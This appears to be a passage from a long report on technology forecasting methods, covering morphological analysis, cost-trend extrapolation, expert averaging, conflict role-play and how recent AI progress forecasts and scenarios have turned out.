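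Checking pairs instead of whole combinations saves more work as the grid grows. A sixth dimension with three values would triple the number of combinations to 729 but add only 45 pairs. Ritchey, who has directed more than 100 computer-aided projects of this kind, describes one on the future of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War. A simplified version of its grid has 2,304 combinations but only 201 pairs. One policy option, giving everyone a shelter of the same quality, contradicts giving priority to any region, so the analysts could remove every combination that included both.

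### Impossible, implausible or unwelcome

Ritchey allows analysts to exclude a pair that is logically contradictory, highly improbable in light of experience, or ethically or politically unacceptable. The table shows five exclusions applied in turn to the storage grid.

| Excluded pair | Reason | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours + seasonal balancing | Logical | 27 | 216 |
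| Days + seasonal balancing | Logical | 27 | 189 |
| Pumped water + building | Empirical | 21 | 168 |
| Batteries + months | Empirical | 27 | 141 |
| Company + seasonal balancing | Value-based | 5 | 136 |

Some exclusions remove fewer than 27 combinations because earlier ones have already removed the rest.

The last exclusion reflects the government's view that no company should control the country's winter reserve. It removes only five combinations, but those are a third of the remaining ones that include seasonal balancing. A later government could still sell the reserve. Something similar happened with natural gas in Germany, where Gazprom, which the Russian state controls, owned the largest gas store. The store was nearly empty when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A planner who had excluded this situation as unacceptable would have removed one of the futures Germany most needed to prepare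 for.

Ritchey tells analysts to make only logical and empirical judgments at first, so that they find out what is possible before deciding what is desirable. In a later overview, Ritchey adds that they should clearly label any exclusions based on values.

This is good advice, but empirical exclusions can rule out a future that later happens. In 2005, an analyst could reasonably have excluded large batteries for balancing daily electricity supply and demand because they cost too much, yet power companies now build them in many countries.

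Small errors also add up. Suppose experts wrongly exclude one in twenty of the pairs that can exist together, and that these errors are independent. In a grid with five dimensions, the future that happens contains ten pairs, so its chance of being kept is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With ten dimensions it contains 45 pairs, and the chance falls to 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. A more detailed grid can therefore be more likely to exclude what happens. If the analysts kept combinations that failed on only one pair, the chances would rise to about 91% and 33%, respectively.

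Excluding pairs can still leave a long list. Ritchey writes that a typical grid shrinks by 90% or even 99%, but the full bomb-shelter grid had more than 500,000 combinations, and 1% of that is still more than 5,000. Software helps by letting analysts fix one value and see what remains possible. In the storage example, fixing seasonal balancing leaves only pumped water or hydrogen, stored for months. Analysts still have to choose which of the remaining combinations to study, and they rely on unstructured judgment unless they add a rule for choosing.

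The pairwise check can also expose vague wording, whether or not it helps a group foresee anything. A group can't decide whether two values are compatible until it agrees on what they mean, so Ritchey calls the check a form of "garbage detection". It could have caught some of the vague wording that made many old technology forecasts impossible to verify. The completed table also records why the group excluded each future. Ritchey has given the same grid to different groups and had them discuss the pairs on which they disagreed. He doesn't report how often they agreed, so readers can't judge how much the results depend on who takes part.

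### Paths through the grid

Russell Rhyne created a version of morphological analysis called field anomaly relaxation at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. He designed it to show how a country could get from one possible future to another, which a list of futures doesn't show. According to daemon.be's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, "relaxation" refers to an engineering technique of filtering repeatedly until a coherent set remains.

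Libarynth's *Field Anomaly Relaxation* sets out four steps. The team forms a rough view of how the future might unfold, chooses dimensions and values, excludes pairs that can't coexist, and places the surviving combinations on a tree whose branches represent possible futures. *Futures Map* describes a further check of each surviving combination as a whole, which can catch problems that checking pairs misses. For example, a bicycle might be cheap and light, cheap and strong, or light and strong, but not all three.

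The exclusions can also help to put changes in order. Suppose the country has state-owned batteries that store power for hours and balance daily demand, and the analysts want a path to hydrogen that stores power for months and balances the seasons. If only one value changes at a time, the only direct route is to switch to hydrogen, then lengthen the storage, then move from daily to seasonal balancing. This is because the analysts have ruled out batteries that store power for months, and storage for a few hours can't balance the seasons.

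A planner could watch for these steps. But the tree has no dates unless the team adds them, and a country might take a route the analysts had excluded, for example by subsidising batteries that lose money. The result also depends on the dimensions the team chooses at the start, since a technology with no place in the grid can't appear on any branch.

### What came out of Zwicky's grids

Zwicky's own career is the best-known argument for the method. Zwicky (1961), in *The March Into Inner and Outer Space*, recalled that his 1943 analysis of all the jet engines that chemical fuels could power led him to several "hydrojet" engines for use under water. In March 1949, Time reported that he had developed such an engine for the US Navy, presumably for torpedoes or anti-submarine devices. Water entered at the front, mixed with a propellant and reacted with it, much as air does with fuel in a ramjet.

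According to Zwicky, the grid led to an unusual design that engineers later developed. But in 1943 he also proposed "terrajet" engines to propel people through solid earth. In 1961 he wrote that nobody else seemed to have seriously considered such vehicles, and they remain unbuilt.

Zwicky's other successes are harder to link to the method. *The Power of Morphological Thinking* (2020), the physicist Freeman Dyson's review of a Zwicky biography, lists several, including the 1933 discovery of dark matter, the unseen mass that holds clusters of galaxies together. But Zwicky said in his Halley lecture that people had perhaps first consciously applied the full method during the Second World War. If so, he discovered dark matter before anyone consciously used the full method, though he may already have been thinking along similar lines.

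Dyson also credits Zwicky's leadership at Aerojet with supplying the rockets that helped American aircraft take off from small carriers. The idea of using rockets to assist aircraft was older than Zwicky's 1943 analysis. *Aerojet Engineering Corporation*, a history of the company's creation up to 1942, traces the idea to an earlier government-funded programme at the California Institute of Technology.

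One of Zwicky's failures was a 1940 proposal to defend Britain with long wires that hung from parachutes or balloons and carried explosives to destroy any bomber that flew into them. The physicist Patrick Blackett rejected the plan because German aircraft could cross the coast much faster than anyone could put the wires in place. Dyson points out that Zwicky never imagined microwave radar or computer-aided code-breaking, both of which gave the Allies an advantage. A grid of ways to destroy an aircraft could list thousands of weapons without including a better way to detect the aircraft.

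Zwicky also tended to treat a possibility as a fact. The astronomer Jesse Greenstein wrote in *Remembering Zwicky* (Engineering and Science, 1974) that Zwicky felt that if a combination was possible, it would exist in nature and scientists should look for it. This habit led him to consider both black holes, which exist, and "pygmy stars", which don't. It may help an astronomer decide where to point a telescope, but a forecaster needs to know which possibilities will happen.

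The size of the grids makes the successes less impressive as forecasts. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) recounts that Zwicky used six dimensions to define 576 kinds of engine in *Morphology of Propulsive Power* (1962). The full grid was certain to contain any later engine that those six dimensions could describe. To show that Zwicky had foreseen which engines would succeed, we would need a short list of the ones he favoured before anyone built them, and a count of how many failed.

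Dyson repeats a joke that the method is infallible but works only if your name is Zwicky. He thinks this is usually true, but makes an exception for Theodore Taylor, who learned the method from Zwicky and used it to design small nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. Taylor's work shows that someone other than Zwicky could use the method, but Taylor was also unusually inventive, and nobody knows what either man would have designed without it.

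### Aircraft engines in 2003

A National Research Council committee later applied Zwicky's idea to aircraft in *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003). It started with ten ways of getting power from fuel: nine heat cycles and the fuel cell, which converts fuel directly into electricity. Combining each with continuous or intermittent operation gave 20 options. The committee ruled out eight of the continuous ones as physically impossible, leaving 12.

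Three ways of pressurising the engine increased the total to 36, and five ways of releasing energy increased it to 180. The committee then set aside three of the energy sources, including solar cells, because they provided enough power only for niche uses, which left 72. Finally, it added eight kinds of propulsion, from propellers to rockets. Most of these work with either continuous or intermittent power but not both, so the total came to 204.

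The committee multiplied the options at each stage without checking every pair. As a result, 27 of the 204 combinations include both a fuel cell and burning the fuel, which contradicts the committee's own description of a fuel cell. A full pairwise check would have removed them.

The committee had also made important exclusions before it started counting. It left out batteries because they would need considerable development before they could power more than niche aircraft. That judgment has held up well, since battery aircraft are still a niche, but the grid has no place for the battery-powered two-seat training aircraft that European regulators certified in 2020. The committee left out nuclear power because of the weight of the shielding and the radioactive hazards. The weight is an engineering estimate, but whether the hazards rule out nuclear power depends partly on how much risk people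 will accept.

The committee thought very few of the alternatives deserved more than passing attention. It singled out a modified form of the Brayton cycle, which jet engines already used and airliners still rely on more than twenty years later. The forecast was sound, but it came from the engineers' judgment of the options, and they could probably have made it without listing 204 of them.

### Do grids help people have ideas?

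Experiments in engineering design avoid some of these problems because they can compare people who use a grid with people who don't, but they measure ideas rather than forecasts. Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, proposed scoring ideas for quantity, quality, novelty and variety. A method may help with one of these but not the others.

In *Comparing Ideation Techniques for Beginning Designers*, 102 first-year engineering students each learned morphological analysis, brainstorming or a set of design prompts, then worked alone on an open-ended design problem. Those who brainstormed produced the most concepts. Filling in a grid takes time that brainstormers can use to come up with more ideas, so the result doesn't show that morphological analysis led to worse ones.

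Users must also fill in the grid themselves. Leahy, Daly and Seifert (2018), in *Supporting idea generation with design tools*, note that novices find it hard to think of new ideas even for the separate parts of a design, so the researchers combined the method with design prompts. A grid of familiar values can produce new combinations but not a new component.

In a more favourable study, design students suggested ideas for a lift serving 1,000 floors, learned morphological analysis and then tried again. The results supported the method, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of a second attempt. Software doesn't necessarily help. First-year mechanical engineering students who used a program to build grids often generated more combinations than they could manage and rarely developed a design beyond the bare combination.

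Experts would probably fill in a better grid than students, so these experiments may understate what the method can do for a technology panel. But the experiments end when the students hand in their ideas, so they don't show whether the ideas that scored well would have succeeded as products.

*Morphological prospection* makes a broader case for the method, citing research in cognitive psychology suggesting that people assess the future better if they have to examine possibilities in detail before they decide. In Tetlock's scenario exercises, however, imagining futures in detail inflated the experts' probabilities. A morphological grid might inflate them less, since its entries are brief and cover every option equally, but that would need testing.

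### Checking a grid against later inventions

Morphological analysis gives no probabilities, so researchers can judge its coverage but not its accuracy. In a fair test, one group of experts could choose ten futures from a grid while a similar group listed ten without one. Years later, judges could compare both lists with what had happened.

Some uses of the method make claims specific enough to check. Álvarez and Ritchey describe a 1991 study at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre that arranged computer input devices in a grid. The researchers used the grid to explain why a mouse works better than a pointer controlled by head movements, and to show which part of the grid was likely to contain a device better than the mouse. Because they identified that part in advance, later devices could prove them wrong.

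Patents allow such tests on a larger scale. In a patent-based grid, analysts or software use the components described in existing patents as values and mark the combinations already patented. The empty cells are candidates for new inventions. Zwicky also treated empty cells as prompts for invention and asked "Why not?" of each one, according to *Morphological Analysis*.

Because patents are dated, researchers can test the method on past data instead of waiting decades for the result. Suppose an analyst builds a grid from battery patents filed up to 2010 and uses a fixed rule to choose the 20 most promising empty combinations, and inventors patent six of them by 2025. If inventors had patented 5% of all the empty combinations by then, 20 chosen at random would have included one success on average, so six would be impressive. If they had patented 30%, a random choice would have done just as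 well on average.

As a second comparison, engineers who have never seen the grid should make their own 20 choices using only what people knew in 2010. The analyst should also count later patents that don't fit the grid because they depend on a component nobody had thought of in 2010. If those patents included the most important batteries of the following fifteen years, a high success rate among the 20 choices made from the grid would mean much less.

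## How do simpler methods compare?

Planners have cheaper options than structured methods. They can extend a trend line, average the forecasts of people who never meet or, when an outcome depends on a few people, have others role-play them. In direct tests, all three have been more accurate than individual judgment, but only on questions that suit them.

### Extending a cost curve

Many technologies get cheaper by roughly the same percentage every year. If something costs *C* today and its cost falls by a share *r* each year, its cost after *t* years is

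*C* × (1 − *r*)^*t*.

Suppose a battery cost $100 five years ago and costs $59 now. Its cost has fallen about 10% a year, since 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59. If the trend continues, the battery will cost 59 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ $21 in ten years. Researchers call this constant percentage decline Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips, even when they apply it to batteries or chemicals. The main alternative, Wright's law or the experience curve, links cost to cumulative production instead of time.

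Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. For each one, they calculated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened.

Their forecasts could go wrong in two ways. Random shocks to the cost build up after the forecast date, and the trend itself may be wrong because it comes from a few noisy years. If the forecaster looks *τ* years ahead and used *m* yearly changes, the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows in proportion to

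*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the mistaken trend. The table shows the square root, which is the typical error in multiples of one year's typical shock.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, and widened their forecast ranges to allow for it.

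A trend forecast can therefore come with a margin of error that researchers have checked against thousands of outcomes, but the margin is wide. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond's method gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. The same trend implied about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual 2023 figure at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars, which is a little less in 2013 dollars. The ten-year forecast was good, but solar is a favorable test because it is famous for its steady fall in cost.

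The choice of technologies also makes the method look better. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They judged this from each technology's whole history, which a forecaster could not have known at the time. Their test therefore measures how well trends continue among technologies that did improve, but not whether a forecaster could have picked them in advance. They also had much less data at long horizons, and beyond 11 years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

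### Trends against experts

Fye and colleagues found quantitative methods the most accurate, but the experts and trend forecasters in their sample were answering different questions. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies, they compared costs in 2019 with earlier forecasts from expert elicitations, in which specialists estimate a range of possible costs and how likely each is. They also calculated what four models based on Moore's or Wright's law would have forecast from the data available at the time.

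The models' ranges, which should have contained the true cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

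For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts from both approaches were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, a change that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

The study covers only six related technologies over at most ten years, and it warns against concluding that models are generally better. Expert elicitations usually omit Delphi's rounds of feedback, so the result doesn't show how a well-run Delphi panel would have done. It does show that a formula can forecast better than experts questioned through a formal procedure.

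### When the trend breaks

Computer memory prices show how badly a trend forecast can fail. The price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, fell by about 36% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices nearly doubled, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that by the third quarter, AI data centres had pushed DRAM revenue 369% above its level a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%, implying that the average price had risen about 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that price was off the old trend by about five times a typical year's shock, so a forecaster relying on the old data would have thought it almost impossible. Prices may return to the trend, but that wouldn't help a company that needed memory in 2026.

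Other breaks are gradual. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, but that the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. A single trend line through the total cost of wind power would not show this slowdown. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35, while solar power falls to about $8.

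If solar and wind kept expanding at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly when deployment slows, which raises the forecast cost of solar power in 2050 to $12–15.

A technology that nobody has built yet has no cost curve to extend, and when the history is short, the forecast depends too much on the analyst's choices. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Several defensible models gave materially different forecasts even when they assumed the same rate of learning. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) warn in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* that analysts can also fit a trend too closely to past data or select the data that suit it.

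### What averaging can and can't fix

Suppose a battery turns out to cost $100, and two groups of three experts had forecast its cost.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Experts' average squared error | Variance of forecasts | Squared error of average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80, $110, $140 | $110 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| $120, $130, $140 | $130 | 967 | 67 | 900 |

In both rows, the last figure is the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. This relationship holds for any set of forecasts, so the squared error of an average forecast can never be larger than the experts' average squared error. Averaging helps the first group a lot because its forecasts fall on both sides of the truth and the errors partly cancel. It helps the second group very little because all three experts' forecasts are too high.

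More experts don't solve this. Suppose everyone in a field relies on the same outdated price report, which makes their forecasts $20 too high, and each expert also makes an independent error of typically $30. The expected squared error of an average of *n* forecasts is

20² + 30²/*n*.

| Experts | Typical error with the shared bias | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | $30 |
| 9 | $22 | $10 |
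| 100 | $20 | $3 |

Averaging removes nearly all the independent error but none of the bias. Even a million of these experts would be only slightly more accurate than three people who were equally inaccurate individually but made entirely independent errors.

The experts' disagreement doesn't reveal this either. With 100 experts, the spread of their answers would suggest a margin of error of about $6 for the average, but the average is off by $20.

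Averaging expert forecasts cannot correct an error that most of the experts share, and forecasts of renewable energy costs have had this problem. Wind costs fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than before, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) write in *Clean technology cost projections* that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

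Baumgärtner and Farmer found the main source of one such bias. They compared their trend with about 570 scenarios from 13 climate and energy models, and 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs in 2040 than the trend's central forecast. Many of the scenarios started from a current solar cost that was too high, and correcting it removed most of the gap. Checking current prices would therefore help more than averaging another 500 scenarios, although nobody knows yet whether the trend is right about 2040.

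Combining methods works only if they make different mistakes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that errors from Moore's and Wright's laws usually have the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the two gains little. Averaging in expert estimates would still have left most of the forecasts that Meng and colleagues studied too high, because the experts' figures were too high as well.

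Forecasters can't correct for bias without knowing its direction, which varies. Experts' forecasts of solar and wind costs were too high, but Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Large Delphi panels have mostly predicted that new technologies would arrive sooner than they did. Raising every energy cost forecast to correct for the nuclear error would have made the solar forecasts worse. A correction therefore needs a record of past forecasts from the same field, which rarely exists for long horizons.

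### Acting out a conflict

Some forecasts depend on what a few people will decide, such as whether a union will strike. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting such decisions. Green gave participants descriptions of six real conflicts they were unlikely to recognise, with a list of possible decisions for each.

People using unaided judgment, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same using their expertise. In the role-plays, each participant played one character, such as a union negotiator or a hospital manager, and met the other characters for up to about an hour. The group's decision became its forecast. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

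| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Company proposes a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American footballers' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company and its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
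| **Average** | **27%** | **28%** | **37%** | **64%** |

Averaging would not have helped the unaided forecasters much. In the first two conflicts, only 5% chose the right answer, far fewer than if they had guessed, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Green thinks role-play does better because it represents the conflict more realistically. Participants have to respond to what the other side does instead of imagining it.

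The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment came from the drug company case. *Role Play Works* reports that in the other five conflicts they were right 28% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided judgment and 61% for role-play. The drug case was the only one in which one side was absent, so the company's board could pursue its own interests without facing its customers. That may suit game theory's assumption that people act rationally and selfishly.

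Six conflicts are a small sample, and the choice of cases may have put game theorists at a disadvantage. Green tested this by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports the results for eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. Game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgment 32% and role-players 62%.

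This answers the complaint about game theory fairly well, but other problems with the cases remain. Green counted 105 role-play forecasts in the second study, but they cover only eight conflicts. The people who wrote the descriptions could have known how the conflicts ended, and might have stressed the details that turned out to matter. Participants chose from a list that included the right answer, whereas a real forecaster may not think of it. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green approached took part, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Even so, role-play beat unaided judgment in all six of the original conflicts, which would happen by luck about once in 64 times if the two were equally good.

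Experts might not have done better than the students. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts without a formal method were right about a third of the time. Forecasters who worked systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, so analogies are a reasonable substitute when nobody can organise a role-play.

Role-play is also fairly cheap. Green estimated that describing a conflict takes about 40 hours, and that ten role-plays with students would bring the total cost to the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time. Persuading people to believe the result may be harder. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors in a new market. The behaviour was so different from what they expected that they ignored it, but a manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

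The main difficulty with using role-play for long-range technology forecasts is that the forecaster has to know who the parties will be, what they want and what they will be deciding. Role-play might help predict how two governments would respond to a proposed export ban next year, but it can't show how many households will buy heat pumps by 2045, because millions of people will make that decision, and some of the companies and governments that influence them may not exist yet.

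### What is left for structured methods

The case for structured methods is strongest where there is no trend to extend. Expert judgment is often the only source of forecasts for a new technology, but experts may be better at describing the technology than at predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is promising, but experts already knew a good deal about how those three technologies had developed, so a new one would be a harder test.

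Structured methods could also help planners prepare for breaks in a trend. For example, a scenario team might have asked what would happen to memory prices if one industry suddenly wanted much of the world's supply. The answer would have been a poor reason to change the central forecast, because it would not have given the date or probability of a shortage, but it could have led a computer maker to check whether it could survive a shortage. Cross-impact analysis could remind forecasters that two trends affect each other, as the cost of solar panels and the pace of building them do.

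Delphi might reduce a shared bias if at least one panellist knows something the others don't. A panellist with this year's solar prices, for example, could correct a panel that was using old ones.

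## How have forecasts and scenarios of AI turned out so far?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, including experts and superforecasters who debated each other for four months. Extrapolating trends has usually been more accurate, and one scenario writer did well over five years. But the forecasts we can check so far covered only one to five years, and nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. The record is therefore weak evidence about which method works best.

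### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 80 superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions, and 89 experts about threats to humanity such as AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers paid them for persuading others.

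As in a good Delphi panel, participants in the tournament began with private estimates and exchanged written reasons. They also had far more time than participants in any laboratory experiment. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The median expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

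Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would learn for decades who was right. They support this with their finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

Some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the announcement. One had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The format may therefore be part of the reason, and live discussion in small groups might have changed more minds.

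### How the tournament's AI questions turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three questions are about scores on standard tests, or benchmarks.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
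|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. On the Olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% has a two-term Brier score of 1.91, and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 1.67. The worst possible score is 2.

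The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. They did worse on climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

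Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but even the median did not beat the trend formula. The questions somewhat favored the formulas, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

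Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it can't.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute also began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The exercise is closer to a repeated poll than to Delphi. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the survey, though formal validation could take several years.

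If the result stands, the panel's forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 was not badly wrong, though it allowed more time than AI needed. The more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off. Their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

The panel also forecast "time horizons", which the evaluation group METR uses to measure progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest for any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*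 (2026).

By then superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on every question. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the time-horizon result shows that the same people underestimated progress only months ahead.

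### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer and member of the panel, compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of his examples.

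| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd), less from most others | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd), less on average from others | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

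Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected low scores by adding points when he should have multiplied. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points at each step gives 12% after four more steps, while doubling each time gives 64%.

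His scoring has limits, since he chose the examples and graded himself. But he does call the 7% chance he gave to AI solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off". He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

### Two scenarios by the same lead author

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. In the best-known assessment of it, *Introducing AI 2027* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed some misses. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected had not arrived.

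Alexander used no scoring rule and was not an independent judge. He was announcing a new scenario that he had helped Kokotajlo write, and in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA* he mentions helping the team with its blog. The story's accuracy is still impressive, because Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. But the assessment has no baseline, because nobody seems to have collected forecasts on the same points from other well-informed people in 2021.

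The new scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Todd treats that timing as the authors' single most likely outcome, which can come earlier than their median. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail, although each added detail made the whole less likely to come true.

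The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded the scenario's first year itself by estimating a "pace of progress". The pace is 50% if events take twelve months to reach the point that the scenario reached in six. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall pace of about 65% for the measurable predictions. The group judged most of the others to be on pace.

This rule is much clearer than Alexander's, but the result still depends on several choices. The predictions were first averaged within each category, such as compute or revenue, and the categories were then combined. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have raised the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, mainly because seven were about compute, which had grown roughly as predicted. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the predicted pace in one version of the forecast and 66% in the originally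 published curve, which contained an error.

Another part of the score reflected a revised estimate of the past. *AI 2027* had predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and the pace on that measure was only 17%. One of its authors explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, was more positive and put events only about one month behind the scenario.

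### The revision of November 2026

The grades soon looked out of date. In early 2026 the authors had estimated from the slow start that AI might go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Then in November METR published a study of progress at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. An index combining many test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

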